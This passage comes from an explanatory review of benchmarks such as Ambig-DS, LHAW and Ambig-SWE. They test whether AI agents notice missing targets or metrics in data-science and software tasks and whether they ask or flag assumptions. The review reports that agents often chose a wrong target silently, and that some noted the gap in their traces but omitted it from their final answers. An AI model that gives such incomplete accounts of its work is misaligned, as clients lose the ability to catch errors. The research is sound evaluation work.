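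The researchers also tried to identify the true targets themselves, using six methods that ranged from simple statistics to asking language models. The methods were right in 49% to 63% of tasks, and none was reliably better than guessing. But with only 51 tasks, this check could miss a sizeable leak of the target's identity, and the 95% confidence interval for the best method runs from 49% to 75%. The order of the columns also gives a slight clue to the target. The true target is val_1 in 31 of the 51 released tasks, so an agent that always picked val_1 would have been right 61% of the time, more often than any of the five agents in the experiment.

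### Full, Ambiguous and Ask

Each agent attempted each task under three conditions. In Full, it received the original task. In Ambiguous, it received the edited task and was not invited to ask questions. In Ask, it received the edited task and could ask one question of an "oracle", a language model with access to the hidden answer.

The oracle was Claude Haiku 4.6. Before fitting any model, the agent could explore the data and then write one question of up to 50 words, or "NONE". The oracle answered only that question, truthfully and in a sentence or two. An agent that asked which column to predict got the column's name, while one that asked how to split the data learned nothing about the target. The oracle refused to give modelling advice. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions discouraged needless questions, and this affected how often agents asked.

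They rescaled all scores to a range of 0 to 1. They used DSBench's relative performance gap for the target tasks and compared the agent with the median Kaggle contestant on the metric tasks.

### Results with the target hidden

| Agent | Score, Full | Score, Ambiguous | Score, Ask | Wrong target, Ambiguous | Wrong target, Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
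| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

Hiding the target lowered scores by 0.10 to 0.29. GPT-5.4 lost the most, although it was one of the two strongest models tested. The losses are too large to be explained by chance. Even for GPT-5.4 Nano, which lost the least, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.02 to 0.18.

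The average for GPT-5.4 shows where the loss came from. It chose the intended target in 27% of Ambiguous runs and averaged 0.85 on them. In 63% it chose another target and averaged 0.14. The remaining 10% produced no valid score and count as zero, which gives

$$0.27 \times 0.85 + 0.63 \times 0.14 \approx 0.32$$

The 0.71 gap between 0.85 and 0.14 probably overstates how much a wrong target lowered GPT-5.4's score. The model averaged only 0.61 in the Full condition, where it knew every target, so the 14 tasks where it guessed correctly were probably easier than the other 37. If it would also have averaged 0.85 on those 14 tasks in the Full condition, it must have averaged about 0.52 on the other 37. Choosing the wrong target then lowered its score on those 37 tasks by about 0.38 per task, which is still most of the 0.52.

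GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the intended target in only about 30% of their valid submissions, whereas choosing at random between val_1 and val_2 would have been right half the time. This may be partly because agents sometimes invented a third target, which was always wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash did this in the bike-rental task. The original Kaggle data include the numbers of casual and registered riders and their total, "count", which is the target. Stoisser and colleagues had removed the two rider columns, but the agent decided that val_1 and val_2 were those columns and trained a model to predict val_1 + val_2. Its score was 0.937 with the full description and 0.692 with the ambiguous one. In the Ask condition, the oracle identified the target and the score returned to 0.937.

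The agent seems to have remembered the competition, including the correct target, but it misidentified the columns. A simple check would have exposed the mistake, because val_1 and val_2 contained the same numbers in a different order, which would be extremely unlikely for two groups of riders. The example is milder than most. Gemini 3 Flash averaged only 0.17 when it chose an alternative target, and it probably did better here because one of the two columns it added together was the real target.

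One answered question recovered 60% to 89% of the lost score, depending on the agent. GPT-5.4 still predicted the wrong target in 24% of Ask runs, even though a truthful answer was available in each.

### Results with the metric hidden

| Agent | Score, Full | Score, Ambiguous | Score, Ask | Different metric, Ambiguous → Ask | Degenerate, Ambiguous → Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5% → 0% | 11% → 11% |
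| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% → 0% | 49% → 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 18% → 0% | 21% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 13% → 3% | 33% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 11% → 0% | 8% → 11% |

Hiding the metric lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.09. The paper describes this as 15% to 35% of the Full score, but that can't be right for GPT-5.4 Nano, whose score fell by about half, from 0.11 to 0.05.

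Agents often framed the problem suitably without being told the metric. Four of the five built a model that suited the intended metric in 51% to 75% of runs, and GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 38%. As the theory would suggest, sensible defaults such as predicted probabilities suit many metrics.

In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. The evaluator used AUC, but the edited description didn't mention it. The agent trained suitable classifiers for the right outcome but defaulted to submitting 0s and 1s, which discarded most of the ranking that AUC measures. This lowered its score to 0.340, compared with 0.589 when it had the full description. When the oracle told it that the metric was AUC, it scored 0.609.

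The researchers sorted the metric runs into categories by having a Claude model read each agent's code, logs and submission five times and taking the majority verdict. A human reviewer changed 5.9% of the verdicts. When the researchers repeated this with GPT-5.4 as the judge, no percentage in the table changed by more than four points.

Stoisser and colleagues combine misframed and degenerate submissions into a single "silent failure" rate of 16% to 62%, but letting agents question the oracle affected the two very differently. Misframing almost disappeared, while degenerate submissions became much rarer only for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers describe the remaining degenerate submissions as a problem for the weaker models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted them in 33% of runs both with and without the oracle.

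For most of these agents, something other than the missing metric probably caused the degenerate submissions. The tasks may have been too hard, or the agents may have given up early. The rate of degenerate submissions in the Full condition would help settle this, but the paper's breakdown covers only the Ambiguous and Ask conditions. Without it, the misframing rate of 5% to 18% is a safer estimate of how often the missing metric led an agent to build the wrong kind of model.

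Misframing doesn't explain all of the lost score either. Gemini 3 Flash pursued a different metric in only 5% of runs, yet it lost more than any other agent. Part of its loss came from runs with the intended metric, which averaged 0.30 in Ambiguous and 0.37 in Ask. Knowing the metric may have helped the agent tune its models, though the set of tasks in these runs also differed between the two conditions.

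### What the agents noticed and what they reported

An agent that picks the wrong target may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and carried on. To distinguish the two, the researchers examined the trace of each Ambiguous run (the record of the agent's reasoning and code) separately from the final answer. The table covers the target tasks.

| Agent | Trace: explicit note of the gap | Trace: vague note | Trace: no note | Answer: flagged assumption | Answer: choice stated only | Answer: no mention |
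|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% | 4% | 65% | 30% |

Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted that the target was unclear in 64% of its traces, but it never told the client that its choice of target was open to correction. Across all five agents, at most 4% of final answers flagged an assumption.

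The agents did often state which target they had chosen. GPT-5.4 named its target in 65% of final answers without inviting a correction, and Stoisser and colleagues count these answers as unflagged. That standard is strict, because a client who knew what val_2 was could still catch the mistake on reading "I trained the model to predict val_2". But the sentence doesn't indicate that another column could have been the target, so a client who didn't know the columns would have no reason to question it.

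The results were clearer in the runs that hid the metric. Four of the agents never mentioned the missing metric in their traces, and Gemini 3 Flash mentioned it only vaguely, in 9% of its traces. No agent flagged an assumption in its final answer, although GPT-5.4 named its metric in 18% of its answers. The agents apparently did not notice that anything was missing, perhaps because a task without a stated metric looks normal and lets the agent start work straight away, whereas one with two unexplained columns looks odd.

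### Objections to the experiment

The tasks gave agents no good way to tell the true target from the decoy, so counting a wrong guess as a failure seems unfair. Stoisser and colleagues reply that the intended target is only a convention for scoring. They wanted to know whether agents notice that they can't tell and then consult the client. On this view, the real finding about the agents is that they didn't flag their guesses, and the 39% to 63% mostly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. An agent that guessed at random and flagged every guess would have lost about as much score.

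The agents also couldn't consult anyone in the Ambiguous condition. In the target tasks, they were even told, "You must run the code yourself and produce the file." The researchers accept that the score alone can't show whether an agent missed the ambiguity or noticed it and carried on, so they examined the traces. They add that nothing stopped an agent from stating its assumption in the final answer. This seems a good reply, since one extra sentence would not have broken any instruction in the task.

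In the Ambiguous version of the target tasks, the researchers not only obscured the target but also replaced the names of the input columns with codes. A modeller who knows that a column is "humidity" can do more with it than one who sees f_07, so the coded names could account for some of the drop in scores. They can't account for most of it, because the columns kept their coded names in the Ask condition, where scores largely recovered. The codes might help explain why scores in Ask stayed slightly below those in Full, which Stoisser and colleagues attribute to remaining failures of execution.

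It is harder to rule out that agents remembered the hidden targets or metrics, because the tasks come from public Kaggle competitions. To check the targets, the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pick the true column using their knowledge of the subject, and the models were right 57% of the time. That audit doesn't cover the metric tasks, where the descriptions kept their original background. If agents remembered some of the hidden metrics, the experiment would understate the harm of leaving out the metric in a task they had never seen. Memory can also mislead an agent, as the bike-rental run shows.

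Scores dropped more on the target tasks, but this doesn't show that hiding the target is worse than hiding the metric, because the two sets of tasks come from different benchmarks with different scoring, and scores on the metric tasks had less room to fall. The researchers also warn against this comparison. Separately, the paper groups the metrics by whether a higher or a lower score is better, and counts 27 of one kind and 12 of the other. These add up to 39, not 61. The paper may have counted distinct metrics rather than tasks, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the scores.

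Claude models drafted the edits, acted as the oracle and judged the metric runs, which might have favoured or handicapped the Claude agent. The researchers repeated the Ask condition for Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the oracle. The gain from asking fell from 0.20 to 0.18 on the target tasks and didn't change on the metric tasks. The other four agents, none of them Claude models, showed the same pattern of losses and recoveries.

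### Newer models and a more realistic gap

Nobody appears to have rerun Ambig-DS on newer models, although its tasks and evaluators are public. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It used a problem that occurs in real data, where past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes, rather than adding an artificial target.

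One of their settings is a child-welfare hotline, whose staff decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Staff want to know how likely another report is if they don't investigate. But the records include many children whose families received an investigation and services, which may have lowered the risk. Suppose staff investigated 80 of 100 similar cases, and another report followed in 8 of those 80 and in 10 of the 20 they didn't investigate. A model trained on all 100 records would estimate the risk at 18%, but the risk without an investigation is 50%. Its low estimates would lead staff not to investigate the cases where an investigation helps most.

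One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff left alone. In symbols, with $X$ for the information about a case, $T$ for whether staff intervened, $Y$ for the recorded outcome and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without an intervention,

$$E[Y(0) \mid X] = E[Y \mid X, T=0]$$

This holds only if staff had no information about the risk beyond $X$ and left at least some cases of every kind untreated. Zhang and Coston also accepted code that included the decision as an input and set it to "no intervention" when predicting, and code that reweighted the untreated cases to represent all cases.

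They repeated the test with patients a health system might enrol in a care programme and jobseekers an agency might enrol in training. Each model received a description of the problem, a list of the columns and ten example rows, and replied with code and an explanation. The "no hint" prompt didn't say that the prediction should be for people who receive no intervention. The "context" prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when the client would use the predictions, but still left the target implicit. The table shows the share of replies whose code suited the intended target.

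| Setting | Six earlier models, no hint | Five newer models, no hint | Earlier models, context | Newer models, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

The newer models did better, but without a hint they still chose the wrong target in most child-welfare and healthcare replies. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 got 24 of 30 replies right and Claude Fable 5.1 got 7 of 30, while the other three newer models together got 3 of 90. When given a short description of how the client would use the predictions, the newer models were right in 448 of 450 replies, so they were evidently already able to apply the right method.

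The high figure for employment may be partly due to memorization. The jobs data come from a job-training experiment that is well known among researchers who study cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included material about it. Zhang and Coston renamed the variables and slightly altered the numbers in the employment and healthcare data, but the models still named the source datasets or related research in some replies.

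The child-welfare prompt named a column to predict, which recorded whether someone reported the child again, so a model that predicted it did what the prompt literally said. But clients who don't know about the problem will write this kind of prompt, and the recorded outcome is then a proxy that neither side has discussed.

The newer models were fairly open about the gap. Without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare replies included an explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code didn't correct for it. Based on the published counts, at least 54% of the replies with unsuitable code in child welfare, 64% in employment and 17% in healthcare included a warning that the code didn't estimate the risk without an intervention. The models were much more candid than the agents in Ambig-DS, although the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and Coston asked for a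 single reply and didn't run the code, whereas the Ambig-DS agents worked through a whole project before summarising it.

Other experiments have removed goals from tasks that don't involve predictive models. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting directory permissions, so that the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. In one task, a request for an exact line count became a request for a suitable summary. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

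When the goal was vague or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57 percentage points. Wrong guesses don't account for the whole drop, because some of those runs stopped to ask for information that the experiment never supplied. When the constraints were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points. This result is closer to silent misframing, because the agents finished the work without following the intended rules.

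In all such experiments, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it misunderstood the task or because it lacked the skill to do it. *LHAW* (2026) addresses this by removing information only from long tasks on which agents make good progress with full instructions. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) separates the two causes by scoring whether a model identifies the intended task before it starts work. The models could talk to the user first, but when users gave incomplete instructions, the models identified the right task only 22% to 32% of the time on average.

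## Experiments on whether agents ask, and when asking pays

### The value of a question

A modeller who notices a gap in a request can ask the client about it, guess silently, or guess and flag the assumption. Suppose the modeller thinks that the likeliest reading has a 70% chance of being the one the client meant. The finished model will score 0.80 if that reading is right and 0.15 if it is wrong. A silent guess therefore scores, on average,

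$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.15 = 0.605$$

A client who always answers correctly would raise this to 0.80, so a question is worth up to 0.195. It also costs the client some time and attention. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess is right, $R$ and $W$ the scores for a right and a wrong reading, and $c$ the cost of the question on the same scale. Asking is better than guessing silently when

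$$c < (1-p)(R-W)$$

Flagging the assumption often does nearly as well. Suppose the client corrects a wrong assumption 80% of the time, and each correction costs 0.10 in delay and extra work. The average is then

$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times (0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.15) = 0.737$$

With $q$ for the chance of a correction and $k$ for its cost, flagging adds $(1-p)\,q\,(R-W-k)$ to the score of a silent guess. As long as a correction costs less than the mistake, this can't be negative, so a modeller who isn't going to ask should nearly always flag. Asking beats flagging only when

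$$c < (1-p)\,[(1-q)(R-W) + qk]$$

In the example that limit is 0.063, so the modeller should ask if a question costs less than that and flag the assumption if it costs more. If the client notices the mistake only after the retention desk has spent a month calling the wrong customers, $k$ might be 0.50, which raises the limit to 0.159.

Stoisser and colleagues use a stricter rule in Ambig-DS: a well-calibrated agent asks if, and only if, more than one framing is plausible. The rule applies regardless of how likely each framing is or how much the choice matters. In the example, if the modeller is 99% sure, a question is worth at most 0.0065, which is hardly enough to justify asking. The two rules rarely conflict on the Ambig-DS tasks because the researchers kept only tasks where the choice of framing mattered.

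The stricter rule does protect against overconfidence. A modeller who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will value the question at 0.0325 instead of 0.195 and probably won't ask. This is a risk with agents, given how often those in Ambig-DS chose the wrong target without flagging it.

The benchmark also gives a rough estimate of how much asking helps. Being able to ask a question raised average scores by 0.06 to 0.20 when the target was missing, but by only 0.03 to 0.09 when the metric was missing. A question about the metric is therefore worthwhile only if asking it takes little time or effort, at least on tasks like these.

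### Where the gaps come from, and what a stated goal reveals

The calculation starts with a gap in the request and a value for $p$. Two theoretical papers address why such gaps exist and how a modeller might estimate $p$.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's stated objective to a contract. Economists expect contracts to be incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every circumstance and writing down all the ones they can foresee would cost too much. Law and custom supply many of the missing terms. In one of the paper's examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human employee would walk around the vase, even without a term about vases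 in the employment contract.

On this view, a client may reasonably leave out the metric and expect a competent modeller to fill most gaps from professional custom. A modeller who asked about every gap would hand the work back to the client. But custom works only if both sides share it and it suits the client's purpose. A customary metric may not suit that purpose, as shown by the popularity of absolute percentage error among business forecasters even though it strongly favours low forecasts.

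*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, treats the stated objective as evidence about the intended one. In simplified notation, with $s$ for the stated objective and $r$ for a candidate intended objective,

$$P(r \mid s) \propto P(s \mid r)\,P(r), \qquad P(s \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,V_r(s)\big)$$

Here $V_r(s)$ is how well a system pursuing $s$ would do by the standard of $r$ in the situations the designer had in mind, and $\beta$ represents how reliably designers choose objectives that work in those situations.

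Suppose a designer writes a robot's reward with only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. The reward would have worked equally well on grass and dirt whether or not the designer wanted the robot to avoid lava, so the fact that it omits lava is no evidence that lava is safe. A robot that reasons this way and plans cautiously will go around the lava. Similarly, if a client asks for "accuracy" after a project in which half the customers left, that request is only weak evidence of what they want when 2% leave.

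The same kind of reasoning can produce a value for $p$. Suppose clients who want to know which customers will leave write "predict which customers we should call" 35% of the time, and clients who want to know which customers a call would persuade to stay write it 15% of the time. If the two kinds of client are equally common, the first reading has a 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15) = 70% chance of being right. In practice the modeller would have to guess those percentages, which is another reason not to trust $p$ too much.

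### Two instructions about asking in Ambig-DS

When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask the oracle one question, they tried two versions of the instructions. In the permissive version, they told the agent only that it could ask. In the conservative version, they told it to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and warned it of a penalty for unnecessary questions. They tested each agent with both versions on the ambiguous tasks, where it should ask, and on the complete originals, where it shouldn't.

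Each cell in the table gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, then the same share for complete tasks.

| Agent | Target tasks, permissive | Target tasks, conservative | Metric tasks, permissive | Metric tasks, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 96% / 2% | 95% / 95% | 16% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 51% / 8% | 79% / 87% | 0% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 5% / 5% |
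| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 33% | 70% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 33% / 4% | 100% / 87% | 0% / 0% |

Under the conservative instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with a missing target and 70% of those with a missing metric, and never asked on a complete task. Gemini 3 Flash did as well on targets but asked on only 16% of the tasks with a missing metric. GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric under this instruction. Under the permissive instruction, it asked on every task with a missing metric but also on 87% of the complete tasks, so its questions are poor evidence that it had detected the omission.

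The researchers combine the two rates into a calibration score. With $A$ for the rate of asking on ambiguous tasks and $F$ for the rate on complete tasks,

$$\text{calibration} = \frac{2A(1-F)}{A+(1-F)}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.97 on target tasks and 0.82 on metric tasks under the conservative instruction. An agent that always asks or never asks scores 0. An agent that tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to ask would score 0.50, and 12 of the 20 combinations of agent, instruction and task type scored below this.

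The formula treats a missed question and a needless one as equally bad, which may not match a client's priorities. By this formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 gets 0 on target tasks under the permissive instruction, because it always asks, and 0.80 under the conservative one. But the chance to ask raised its average score on ambiguous target tasks by 0.20. If half of a client's tasks are ambiguous, always asking raises the average score by 0.10, with one question per task. The conservative instruction would raise it by about 0.067, with about one question for every three tasks, assuming that its questions are just as useful. Always asking is therefore better for any client who would give up less than about 0.05 in score to avoid a question.

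Needless questions were rarely about anything the agent had to know. On complete tasks, the judge found a genuine gap behind the question in at most 6% of any agent's runs. With complete target tasks and the permissive instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about style in 88% of runs. On complete metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made out-of-scope requests, such as for modelling advice, in 85% of runs. Some questions repeated information already in the prompt.

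Asking a question didn't guarantee the right target, even on ambiguous tasks. Under the permissive instruction, GPT-5.4 Nano asked on every task with an ambiguous target but still predicted the wrong target in 18% of runs. In those runs, it must have asked about something else or failed to use the answer. Under the conservative instruction, agents often chose a default without asking. This was the usual failure, as they asked about the wrong topic in at most 8% of runs.

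The score gains reported for Ambig-DS come from the permissive instruction, under which most agents also asked questions on most of the fully specified tasks. A client who used the conservative instruction to get fewer interruptions would presumably lose most of the gain on metric tasks with four of the five agents.

GPT-5.4 probably didn't weigh asking about the metric and decide against it, because its traces in the Ambiguous condition contain no mention of the gap. Staying silent might have been a sensible decision, since asking would have gained it about 0.04 on average and the instruction threatened a penalty of unknown size. But that penalty doesn't explain why it didn't flag an assumption, which would have required almost no effort from the client.

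### Asking in software and search tasks

Software repair is a convenient setting for measuring how much answers help an agent, because automated tests show whether a repair works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten each of 500 real issue reports from public Python projects into a vague summary. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report.

The researchers first required the agents to ask questions. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The researchers then gave each agent either a full report or a summary, let it choose whether to ask, and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table gives the agents' error rates in the same form as the Ambig-DS results, with the rate of asking on vague summaries first and on full reports second.

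| Agent | Neutral instruction | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

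As in Ambig-DS, the instructions changed how often most agents asked, but only the best agents could reliably distinguish tasks that needed a question from those that didn't. Deepseek-v2 asked less often when the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. The two kinds of task should have been easy to tell apart, since the summaries were plainly shorter and vaguer than the full reports.

The problem persisted in later models. *LHAW*, by the data company Scale AI, tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 285 incomplete versions of long tasks. On its software-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 used the option to ask in 81% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve by that measure, though it already solved 79% without asking. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

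The Scale researchers say that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the burden of interrupting someone, but they leave the full calculation to future work. They did test whether agents respond when told how burdensome an interruption would be. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured its progress through tasks that require several software tools. Without asking questions, it reached 39.3% of the checkpoints.

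| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

By a rough estimate from these figures, the 124 questions put to the executive gained about 40 points each for the run in which the agent asked them. With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions, which gained about 32 points each. It asked the supervisor 80 more than that, and these gained only about 9 points each. These estimates assume that the agent repeated its earlier questions and added new ones, which may not be quite true. If the assumption holds, the first questions were worth a considerable interruption, but the last were worth asking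 only if the user had time to spare.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked more often when the answer mattered more. It asked 0.99 times per run when the missing information was essential and the user was the supervisor, compared with 0.22 times when agents could infer it and the user was the executive.

How information is removed from a task can affect whether an agent notices the gap. In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, the Scale researchers either deleted information or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrases often led the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while deletion sometimes made the gap easier to recognise. Ambig-DS also replaced its metrics with a vague phrase, which may partly explain why its agents so rarely noticed the gap.

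DiscoBench, from Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University, tests agents that research questions on the web, with 463 ambiguous points across 211 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the 11 models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, noticed factual errors in a question most easily because the errors led to contradictions. They were worse at noticing that a question allowed several criteria for ranking or evaluation, as a machine-learning request does when it leaves out the metric, because an agent can pick one criterion and never meet a contradiction.

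At DiscoBench's ambiguous points, agents that searched and then asked the user succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents chose when to ask and may have searched longest at the hardest points. Still, the results suggest that more searching is a poor substitute for asking when only the user has the answer.

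Telling the agents to watch for ambiguity improved their detection of it more than their task completion. A combined measure of detection rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of tasks they completed correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Qwen3.6 Max's weakness was instead that it rarely asked questions. It averaged only 0.07 per task without the hint, but 89.5% of the questions it did ask led to progress.

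In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) focus on the quality of the questions models ask. They made 2,250 ambiguous tasks from 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. GPT5-Coder was best at finding missing requirements, asking about 66% of them in its first reply and recovering 95% by the end of a conversation. It took an average of 1.5 turns to clarify each one, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Every task in the benchmark is ambiguous, so these scores don't show whether a model would ask unnecessary questions about a complete problem.

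None of these experiments includes newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which might be better at knowing when to ask.

### Training a model to ask

Instructions mostly change how often agents ask overall, so several groups have tried training instead. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents a benchmark, AskBench, and a training method that uses rubrics to reward a model for seeking clarification. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to question users on behalf of a software agent.

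To estimate which information mattered most, the researchers first hid different parts of issue reports in 700 test cases, which lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Hiding error messages and similar details of the failure seemed to do the most harm, though the estimates for different kinds of information overlapped.

They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, first on 3,000 examples of good questions and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out questions and receives a reward for good ones. The reward is the average of four scores:

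$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{specific}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{important}})$$

The reward for a set of questions has four parts: the share that the report doesn't already answer, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, the share that the full report could answer, and the average importance of the information requested, based on the earlier estimates. Together they serve as a proxy for the value of an answer. Training didn't use the more direct reward, whether the agent then fixed the bug, because running the agent for every set of questions would have been too expensive.

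The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete reports, with the same software agent doing the repairs each time.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| CLARITI after the first stage of training | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the "answerable" reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
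| CLARITI without the "important" reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI fixed 92 bugs and GPT-5 fixed 89, effectively a tie, but CLARITI is a much smaller model and needed about 40% fewer questions. That is an improvement for a client who finds questions burdensome.

The reasons for this result are less certain. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent, because success fell to 24.4% when they removed the "answerable" reward. But GPT-5 Nano asked more questions than the model without that reward, with the same share answerable, and the agent still fixed 29.6% of the bugs. The paper also contradicts itself about which information reports most often lack. Its table lists error information as missing in 65% of incomplete reports, while the text gives that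 figure for expected behaviour. The researchers argue that what users most often leave out isn't what agents most need, but the table suggests the two are the same.

CLARITI's main test used only incomplete reports, so it measured the choice of questions more than the decision to ask. Testing that decision properly would also require complete reports, as in Ambig-SWE. In one published example, CLARITI's model asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. It is unclear whether CLARITI's method would work for unstated targets and metrics, because a bug report usually describes something that visibly went wrong, whereas a modelling request with no metric can look complete.

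### What simulated clients leave out

In all these experiments, the client was a language model or a script to which the researchers had given the missing information, and it usually replied truthfully and at once. Real clients may not know the answer. If an agent asked the telephone company's manager whether the desk should call the customers most likely to leave or the ones a call would persuade to stay, the manager might choose the first because the difference had never come up.

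Mistaken answers reduce the value of asking. If the client's answer is right with probability $a$ and the modeller always follows it, asking beats a silent guess only when

$$(a-p)(R-W) > c$$

In the opening example, the value of a question falls from 0.195 to 0.0975 if the client is right 85% of the time. A client who is right 70% of the time adds nothing, because the modeller's own guess is just as good. A client who is right less often makes the model worse, and the modeller can then cite the client's instructions to justify it.

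Some of the simulated users had limits. The scripted users in ClarEval sometimes gave partial answers or introduced a new ambiguity. The user in Ambig-SWE replied that it didn't have the information if the full report didn't contain the answer. But it could name the files that needed changing, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of the bugs when it obtained file locations and 38% when it didn't, although the two groups of bugs may have differed in difficulty. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users.

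The experiments also didn't penalize agents for waiting. Ambig-DS didn't count the oracle's response time towards the agent's time limit, and the busy executive in *LHAW* was only described in the prompt. In practice, an agent that stops at midnight to ask a question may lose eight hours, and a client who receives ten questions from ten agents may stop reading them carefully. These effects would raise $c$ and lower $a$, and both changes favour flagging an assumption over asking a question.

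The gaps in Ambig-SWE's summaries were also artificial. Ambig-SWE compared these summaries with vague reports that users had written, and found that the users' reports contained more code, error messages and links. A real request may therefore look more complete than a simulated one while still lacking the crucial detail, which would make it harder for an agent to tell that it should ask.

Other simplifications probably made asking look less useful than it is. Ambig-DS allowed only one question, but in a conversation the modeller could follow up a confused answer. A client who can't name a metric may still be able to say which of two models makes the more acceptable mistakes, which is the idea behind metric elicitation. A good question can also make the manager realise that a list of likely leavers isn't what the desk needs. The simulated clients couldn't change their minds this way because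 the researchers had fixed their goals in advance.

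## Experiments that give many analysts the same question and data

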